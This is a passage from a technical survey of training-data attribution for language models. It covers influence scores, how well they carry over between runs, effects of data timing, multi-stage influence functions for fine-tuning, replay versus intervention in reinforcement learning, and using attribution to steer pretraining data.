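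The results for the smaller model fit this explanation. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Deng and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of remaining steps when they left out single examples. The smaller model's best scores, 0.97 to 0.99, came from windows with 512 blocks per step, but these were only 25 steps long. Its window with 64 blocks per step may have failed (0.08) because of small batches, more steps or both.

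A short window also makes the problem easier, because it measures a block's effect on the model at most 100 steps later, while the larger model trained for 91,553 steps in all. A score from step 2,114 could be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to the block's effect on the finished model, since later arithmetic might teach the same thing. The scores explain a small fall in loss. The number of test problems solved hardly changed within the windows, and most of the jump in accuracy came later.

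### What carries over to another run

The team then compared the scores of the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.010 to 0.091. Between runs with different random seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. Two runs shared about as many of their top 5% of blocks as expected by chance.

The block rankings from the large-batch window and the window trained with Muon correlated at only 0.012 because the blocks had different effects in the two runs, not because the scores were inaccurate. When checked against retraining, the scores reached at least 0.97 for the large-batch window and 0.84 for the Muon window. Because the removed subsets were random, the scores could predict their effects this well only if they got most of the variation between individual blocks right.

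The runs' scores may still share a small component. Suppose each run's scores combine a part common to all runs with an independent part, and any two runs correlate at 0.05. One run's scores would then correlate at about 0.22 with the average over all possible runs, and the mean of 20 runs would correlate at about 0.72. Researchers often average scores over several trained models for this reason, as Vary and colleagues describe. Reliable claims about single examples require a lot of compute, because each additional run needs its own attribution.

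Patterns across families of data were much more stable. The researchers took the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks in each window and compared each family's share of these groups with its share of all the data. They also deleted one family at a time and retrained from the checkpoint where the skill first appears.

| Family | What it contains | Share of the most helpful / most harmful blocks, relative to its share of the data | Problems solved after deletion |
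|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Problems solved step by step in the test's format | 2.64 / 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | Unconnected single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 2.14 / 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | The same kind of steps written as code | 1.39 / 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | The steps written as sentences | 1.21 / 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | Filtered web pages | 0.16 / 0.19 | 163 |
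| Random blocks | A mixture, deleted as a control | – | 148 |

Similar proportions appeared across seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, but they indicate how sensitive the model is to each family, not whether that family helps. Worked examples are common among both the most harmful and the most helpful blocks, and each family's average score is close to zero and changes sign between windows. A developer therefore can't decide from these proportions alone whether to add more worked examples.

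The deletion runs measure net benefit, but the results for worked examples and web text have other possible explanations. Worked examples are the only family in the test's format, and these models solve at most 2% of problems stated in ordinary English, so the effect of deleting them may come from losing the format rather than the arithmetic. Deleting web text raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, which could explain the improvement. The clearest result is for primitive facts, which share neither the test's format nor its chains of operations. Deleting them reduced the number of problems solved by 22, averaged over three runs. For the smaller model, the drop was 9, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

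The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order by sensitivity and by how much deleting them hurt performance. Two rankings of four families would match by chance about once in 24 times.

The proportions also changed over time. Worked examples were most overrepresented before the skill appeared, and primitive facts were most overrepresented while it was forming. By the last window, all the families were closer to their share of the data. In the fully trained smaller models, web text became more common among the most helpful blocks because those models had already trained on every arithmetic block, while the web blocks were new. A change in influence late in a run can therefore reflect repetition rather than a new stage of learning.

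### Choosing batches only early and late

Wang and colleagues tested their influence curve for Pythia-410M by changing when they selected data. During selection, they drew twice as many texts as a batch needs and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of a validation batch. The rest of the time, they chose texts at random. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 achieved 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only in the opening phase, less than 4% of training, achieved about half of it.

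This result fits the low stretch in the middle of their curve. It doesn't test the influence scores, because the selection used gradient similarity at the current step. It also doesn't show that selection in the middle is useless. Selection in the middle could help a good deal by itself but add little to the other two periods, if selecting at different times brings much the same improvement. Selecting for an equal number of steps in the middle would be a fairer comparison.

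According to Wang and colleagues, every run still goes through the whole dataset, so selection affects when the model sees a text, not whether it does. This rules out a simple difference in total data as the explanation. The stated proportions are harder to reconcile. They report that the early-and-late strategy reduces the computation needed for selection more than fivefold, which implies a run of fewer than 22,500 steps. The first 2,000 steps would then be at least 9% of training, so either the phase said to take up less than 4% of training is shorter than 2,000 steps or one of the figures is wrong.

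### Abstract data before, during or after language

Moving a fixed block of data to different points in training is a more direct test of timing. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues did this in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), using sequences that contain no language. Each sequence adds symbols to a stack or removes the top one, and the model must then list what remains. For example, adding A, adding B, removing the top symbol and adding C leaves C on top of A.

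They trained a model with 135 million parameters on 2.69 billion tokens of English web text and inserted the stack training at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They paused the language training and its learning-rate schedule during the stack training. They then fine-tuned each model on three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table shows F₁ scores, which measure how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

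| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Stack data first | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Stack data last, lowest learning rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Stack data last, highest learning rate | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |

Placing the stack data in the middle of language training gave smaller gains than placing it first. These runs are the best evidence here for an effect of timing itself, because the amounts of language and stack data are the same in every run. The stack data helped more at the start than three quarters of the way through, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the most recent data had the largest effect.

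The comparison with stack data placed last is harder to interpret because it combines the loss of an early benefit with the harm of disrupting a trained language model just before fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, the extra training probably damaged what the model had just learned about language. Lower rates brought the scores back towards the baseline, but the model may also have learned less from the stack task. Inserting the stack data during language training largely avoids mixing these effects because more language data follows.

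The early advantage persisted at every language-training checkpoint that Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned, even though the loss on ordinary text was about the same with and without stack data. Even a perfectly accurate influence score based on that loss would therefore have missed the effect. The benefit is also specific to the kind of data, since replacing the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest symbol instead of the newest, gave worse results than language training alone. The 135-million-parameter results come from three pretraining runs per setting. It is unknown how much the best timing depends on the kind of data.

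### Another domain before English

Harwani and Zheng's experiments in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* changed both the amount of data and its timing. Models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on either English or one other domain (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three of every four steps used English and the fourth used the other domain. Models that began with the other domain finished with a higher loss on English, but they had also trained on much less English.

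| Training | English in the first half | English in the second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other domain first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other domain first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

Harwani and Zheng call the effect primacy bias and argue that early data takes up capacity that a small model cannot easily reuse. They say each half was largely enough for the models to converge, which would make the amount of English less important. But the higher loss could still come from seeing less English, from seeing it later, or from both.

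Exposure Therapy, the proposed remedy, replaces 30% of all training steps with steps on English text from the later corpus. It lowered the English loss and the combined loss on both domains. The extra English could explain the lower English loss. The combined loss could have fallen because the training mixture was more even, since the combined test gives the two domains equal weight.

Their experiments on small image networks are more informative about timing, because the amount of training on the correct task differed by much less than in the language runs. They trained a network for 30,000 steps on either correctly labelled or randomly labelled images, then for another 120,000 steps in which three quarters of the updates used correct labels. Networks that started with correct labels therefore got 120,000 updates on the correct task, and those that started with random labels got 90,000.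 At the end, small networks that had started with random labels were still less accurate, while the largest were almost unaffected.

The code experiments in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* allow a better check on the effect of quantity. Mixing in a large share of code brought the largest gains when it started early, but it did harm when it started late, and a smaller share then worked better. For any starting point, a larger share means more code in total, so a shortage of code cannot explain the harm.

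### Single examples, families of data and whole runs

For single examples, retraining supports precise claims only about one run over a short period. If the scores for a particular 100-step window have passed a retraining test, we can say that a block lowered the loss over those steps. This doesn't justify calling the block helpful for training in general, because changing the seed alone reorders the ranking almost completely. Even within one run, claims about a block's effect on the finished model are unreliable when training continues for thousands of steps after the block is used.

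Claims about families of related documents can hold beyond one training run, but usually only on average. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents about a fact consistently made language models more likely to learn it, and removing them made learning it less likely. But adding documents did not guarantee that a model learned a given fact, and removing them did not always prevent it.

Claims that a family matters at a particular time have less support. Shinnick and colleagues found a lasting benefit from early exposure to one artificial task. In *MathaMAGICal*, the evidence for a shift from worked examples to primitive facts comes from influence scores, and all the deletions at 152 million parameters began at the same checkpoint. To test that shift, researchers could delete each family at several stages, repeat each deletion with several seeds, and follow every run to the end of training.

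## Attributing a behaviour when training has several stages

Developers usually train language models in several stages. After pretraining, they fine-tune the model on a smaller dataset, such as questions with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own outputs and the rewards for them. A pretraining text affects the finished model only through the parameters at the start of the next stage, so its influence depends on how later stages change those parameters.

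### Why one influence function over all the data fails

Bae and colleagues object to the simplest approach, which is to pool the pretraining and fine-tuning data and apply the classical formula to the fine-tuned model. They argue that this treats the final parameters as optimal for both datasets, which they often aren't, because fine-tuning can make the model worse on the pretraining data.

Suppose the commuter has settled on a guess of 33.75 minutes, the mean of her four journeys, and then changes jobs. Her first two journeys to the new job take 22 and 28 minutes. She now picks the guess that minimises the average loss on these two journeys plus a penalty of one eighth of the squared difference between her new and old guesses, which gives 26.75 minutes. The query is a later journey of 29 minutes to the new job, and the training example whose influence we want to measure is the 30-minute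 journey to her old job.

| Method | New guess without the 30-minute journey | The 30-minute journey |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating both stages without it | 27.00 | Harmful |
| Classical formula on all six journeys | 26.21 | Helpful |
| Multi-stage formula | 26.94 | Harmful |

The classical formula gets the direction wrong because it uses the gradient of the 30-minute journey at her final guess of 26.75, where that journey pulls the guess up. The same journey had pulled her old guess down. Without that journey, the old guess would have been 35, and the new one would have ended up closer to 29. The formula also assumes that the average gradient over all six journeys is zero at 26.75, but it is −4.08.

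### Passing influence through the second stage

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, calculate a pretraining example's effect one stage at a time. They first estimate how giving the example more weight would shift the pretrained parameters, and then how that shift would change the result of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning sometimes freezes most of the pretrained network and trains only a new final part. A change in the frozen parameters then affects the prediction on a query both directly and by changing which final part fits the fine-tuning data best. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a frozen parameter of 2 and then by a trained parameter of 3, and an overall factor of 6 fits the fine-tuning data best. If leaving out a pretraining example raised the frozen parameter to 2.1, the overall factor would be 6.3 with the trained parameter still at 3. But fine-tuning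 would now choose about 2.86 instead, which brings the factor back to 6, so the example has no influence on the fine-tuned network's predictions.

When fine-tuning updates all the parameters, the link is harder to define. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, fine-tuning to convergence would reach it from any starting point, and pretraining would have no influence at all. Real fine-tuning tends to end near the pretrained parameters. Chen, Si and colleagues represent this with a penalty on the distance from them, like the commuter's. With a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance, the formula is

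influence of z on q = −α ∇ℓ(q; θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ_pt)

Here θ_pt and θ_ft are the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters, and H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the two training losses. The two factors on the right give the shift in the pretrained parameters, as in the classical formula. The middle factor, together with α, gives how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ, the fraction that remains is α/(σ + α). For the commuter, α is 0.25 and the curvature is 1, so a fifth of the shift remains. Removing the 30-minute journey raises her old guess by 1.25 minutes and her new one by 0.25.

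With α at 0.0001, only 0.01% of a shift remains where the curvature is 1, but half remains where it is 0.0001. A pretraining example therefore influences the fine-tuned model mainly in directions where the fine-tuning loss is almost flat. Changing α changes the relative weight of these directions, so it can change the ranking of examples. But developers usually fine-tune without this penalty, so their training setup doesn't provide a value for α. SOURCE avoids the penalty by treating each stage as a segment with its own learning rate and number of steps.

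Chen, Si and colleagues report that their predictions correlated well with the actual influence of pretraining data across several tasks. Influence depended heavily on how similar the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks were and how many fine-tuning examples there were.

### Tracing facts in a fine-tuned language model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, adapted the method to language models in which fine-tuning updates every parameter. They approximate both Hessians with EK-FAC, fitting one set of matrices to the pretrained model and pretraining data, and another to the fine-tuned model and fine-tuning data. They also compute each gradient using the model from its own stage. The method therefore still works if fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for example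 to sort texts into two classes instead of predicting tokens. They drop the minus sign and the α at the front of the formula, so a helpful example has a positive score.

To check the assumption that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model, they compared the pretrained and fine-tuned weights in two pairs of models. The distance between them was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. The penalty would have added 0.0184 to a final training loss of 1.61 in one pair and 0.0047 to a loss of 0.82 in the other. These results make the penalty plausible, but they do not show that a change in the pretrained model would carry through fine-tuning as the formula predicts. Testing that would require repeating both stages.

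Bao and colleagues' main test was fact tracing, which means finding the sentences that state a fact the model is asked about. The fine-tuned model was BLOOMZ-560m, a version of BLOOM-560m trained to follow instructions. They ran three trials of 200 questions, such as where a particular person was born. The candidates for each question were all the sentences that state the fact, the 100 sentences with the most similar wording, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. They measured the share of correct sentences that reached the top ten and the mean reciprocal rank, in which a question counts for 1 if a correct sentence comes first and a quarter if the first correct one is fourth.

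The multi-stage function did better on both measures than four other methods when the damping constant was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸: word overlap, similarity of internal activity, a plain product of gradients, and an influence function computed only on the fine-tuned model. Its advantage over the last two was small at 10⁻⁴, because heavy damping makes the three methods nearly the same. Bao and colleagues describe even the best results as far from perfect retrieval.

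Part of the shortfall may come from the test. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's three most probable predictions. BLOOMZ-560m answered 45.85% of the questions correctly, compared with 5.08% for the pretrained model, so for more than half of the questions there may have been no learned fact to trace. But when the models had to fill in a missing word in a sentence, the scores were almost equal, at 26.27% after fine-tuning and 25.48% before. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to answer questions using what it already knew, which is a good reason to trace the facts to pretraining.

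A text can also influence an answer without stating the fact. Many sentences about people's birthplaces could teach a model to answer birthplace questions with a city, and a correct influence method should credit them. Fact tracing counts that credit as an error, so it is only an indirect test of influence. Bao and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with a slower solution of the same single-stage formula in a language model of about 1.6 million parameters. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those of the slower solution, against 0.22 for a plain product of gradients. This comparison tests how well EK-FAC approximates the curvature, but not whether the formula predicts the effect of removing a text.

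### When a model's actions determine its later data

All the methods so far keep the later data fixed when they remove an example. This is reasonable when the data were prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, however, an update changes what the model does next, and therefore which data it trains on later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to leave out an update. *Replay* gives the altered model the same later data as the original run. *Intervention* keeps everything up to the update but lets the altered model collect its own data afterwards.

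Suppose the commuter can choose between a bus that always takes 40 minutes and a train that always takes 20. She first guesses 30 minutes for the bus and 32 for the train. Each day she takes whichever she expects to be faster, then moves her guess for it halfway to the actual time. On Monday she takes the bus, and her guess for it rises to 35. On Tuesday she therefore takes the train, and her guess for it falls to 26. Leaving out Monday's update means she still takes the bus that day but doesn't change her guess.

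| | Original run | Replay without Monday's update | Intervention without Monday's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's journey | Train, 20 minutes | Train, 20 minutes | Bus, 40 minutes |
| Final guess for the bus | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Final guess for the train | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| Loss on a 40-minute bus journey | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Loss on a 20-minute train journey | 18 | 18 | 72 |

Under replay, Monday's update helps her predict the bus and has no effect on the train. Under intervention, it helps her predict the train, because she would not have tried the train without it. It has no effect on the bus, because she would have learned the same thing on Tuesday. No method that differentiates through the recorded journeys can find the effect on the train, since Monday's gradient does not change her guess for the train.

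Replay and intervention can even have opposite signs. Rege proves this for a learner that chooses between two options, A and B, and raises the probability of an option that earns a reward. The increase is larger for options it was unlikely to choose. In a simple case, both options always pay. The learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing A, chooses it, and raises the chance to 50%. With a suitably large second update, the chance of choosing A ends as follows:

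| Second choice | Final chance of A in the original run | Final chance of A without the first update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| B | 1.8% | 2.3% |

With either second choice, leaving out the first update raises the final chance of A slightly. The average under replay therefore rises from 50% to 51.1%. But without that update, the learner would choose A in the second round only 25% of the time, and the average under intervention falls to 26.7%. (The paper's own explanation of the reversal has the learner receive a reward of zero first. Its proof uses a reward of 1, and in this learner a reward of zero causes no update.)

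Rege shows that, for small changes in weight, the effect under intervention equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the changed probabilities of later data. The effect of the complete removal above can be split the same way. Replay contributes 1.1 percentage points, and the shift from A towards B in the second round contributes −24.4, for a total of −23.3.

Calculating the correction requires knowing both the result of replay for every possible future and how the probabilities of those futures depend on the learner. Rege constructs environments that have identical records and replay results but differ in how the same change to the learner affects later data.

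We can calculate the correction from records if the learner affects later data only through its choices and we know the probabilities of those choices. In the example, a record with A as the second choice gets a weight of 25/50, or 0.5, and one with B gets 75/50, or 1.5. The weighted average of the replayed results is then 26.7%, the same as under intervention. This works only if the original learner could have made every choice the altered learner might make. The commuter had no chance of taking the bus on Tuesday after updating her guess, so her records cannot show what would have happened if she had.

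A language model trained on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed reward rule could meet these conditions, because developers know the probability of every token it produces. A chatbot whose users ask different questions after it changes would not meet them, unless developers also knew how the users respond. Multiplying the weights over a long run could also let a few records dominate the average, since a hundred weights of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

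Rege also proves that replay is a good approximation when the learning rate is small and no choice is nearly certain, because the gap between the two effects then shrinks with the square of the learning rate. An intermediate method lets the later data change for a limited number of rounds and then keeps their probabilities as they were in the original run, so it leaves out only the corrections from the remaining rounds.

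### Attributing an internal component

The behaviour to explain can be an output or the working of a part inside the model. The method that Chen, Luo and Pan used to trace an induction head can be applied to other parts of a model. It requires choosing a measure for finding the part, the parameters that belong to it, and a probe of how well it works. They also studied previous-token heads, and their retraining tests gave similar results for both kinds of head in Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters.

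The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total helpful influence. In Pythia-14M, the highest-scoring sequences for one induction head overlapped substantially with those for other induction heads, but not with those for other kinds of heads. This is evidence that the scores depend on a head's function and not only on its position in the network.

However, the calculation includes only the chosen head's parameters, so a text that improves a previous-token head gets no credit for making an induction head possible unless it also changes the induction head's own parameters. The evidence is also weaker for larger models. Chen, Luo and Pan computed scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them, so the support there is that the top-ranked texts look plausible.

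They then used a language model to describe the patterns in high-scoring sequences and write code that generates similar ones. The generated data made induction heads form sooner in models of several sizes, even when the patterns came from the smallest model. So repetitive structure, a general property of the data, was useful outside the training run in which they found it.

### Why influential past data may not be the best data to use next

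Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that developers should look for properties of this kind instead of simply adding more of the most influential texts. Data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. The commuter's first 40-minute journey, for example, brought her guess close to the query, but another would have pushed it too far. Data with little influence so far may also become useful once the model has learned something else.

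A developer deciding what data to use next needs to know how a particular change in the data would affect a chosen measure, given the current checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and the remaining training budget. An influence score for past data estimates the effect of data already used in training, so even if the score is accurate, a decision about future data requires its own experiment.

Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxic outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to its training data. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21%. Common function words and isolated unusual tokens in harmless text had raised many of the document scores. Suppressing small groups of influential tokens during pretraining instead cut toxicity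 to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, with little loss of fluency. The original scores reflected a real connection between the data and the toxicity, but removing whole documents was the wrong way to act on it.

The token choices also worked in models with up to a billion parameters, but these models trained on the same text collection. Matlin and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether the underlying property would help select data from a new collection. They propose comparing criteria derived from attribution with ones that need less compute, such as perplexity or a text classifier, on data that wasn't used to find the criteria. Each method would get the same total compute, including what attribution uses. Their position fails if the criteria derived from attribution don't perform better than the others.

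The paper proposes a way to judge attribution but reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show that attribution improves pretraining. Its standard also doesn't apply to every use of attribution. Someone who wants to know why an existing model gives a wrong answer may need only an accurate account of its past training.

### What a complete attribution must state

Rege argues that an attribution is not fully specified until it states what is changed, what happens to the later data, and what is measured. Two attributions can agree on all three and still differ because they cover different periods or different training runs. A complete attribution therefore has five elements, and changing any one of them can change the answer:

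- **The behaviour.** Under intervention, Monday's bus journey affects the commuter's prediction for the train but not for the bus.
- **The data.** Removing one of a hundred similar texts may do nothing, while removing all of them has a large effect.
- **The period.** This includes both when training used the data and when someone measured the behaviour. A text can matter a great deal a hundred steps later and hardly at all to the finished model.
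- **The counterfactual.** Changing an example's weight slightly, removing it and replacing it with something else are different changes. It also matters whether later stages are repeated and whether their data can respond.
- **The run or runs.** Rankings of individual text blocks in the arithmetic experiments hardly carried over to a new random seed.

Bao and colleagues asked dolly-v2-3b, a version of Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned to follow instructions, where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. According to the Wikipedia article with the highest multi-stage influence on this answer, fortune cookies are not a tradition in China, and bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. The article contradicts the model's answer, but someone might take its high influence to mean that the model learned the wrong answer from it.

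| Element | What the result covers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The fine-tuned model's loss on its own answer to one question |
| Data | One article, from a set preselected for similarity in meaning to the question |
| Period | Pretraining as a whole, with the effect measured after fine-tuning |
| Counterfactual | A small change in the article's weight, followed by fine-tuning on the same data |
| Run | One pretrained model and one model fine-tuned from it |

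The result supports the narrower claim that, of the Wikipedia articles most similar to the question, this one would have raised the probability of this model's answer the most if it had been given slightly more weight during pretraining, by the formula's estimate. The article is relevant partly because only articles similar to the question were considered. Its influence might come from its many mentions of fortune cookies and Chinese restaurants together, but the score isn't enough to confirm that.

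Testing the stronger claim requires retraining. Researchers could resume Pythia-2.8B from a public checkpoint before it first trained on the article, leave the article out, finish pretraining and repeat the fine-tuning. They would need several runs with different seeds, and control runs that leave out a random article of similar length. If the model still answered "China" just as often, the article would not have been necessary for the mistake. Leaving out all texts that connect fortune cookies with China would then test whether the model had learned the answer from those texts as a group. To find out when they mattered, the researchers would leave them out of different parts of pretraining and repeat the fine-tuning each time.
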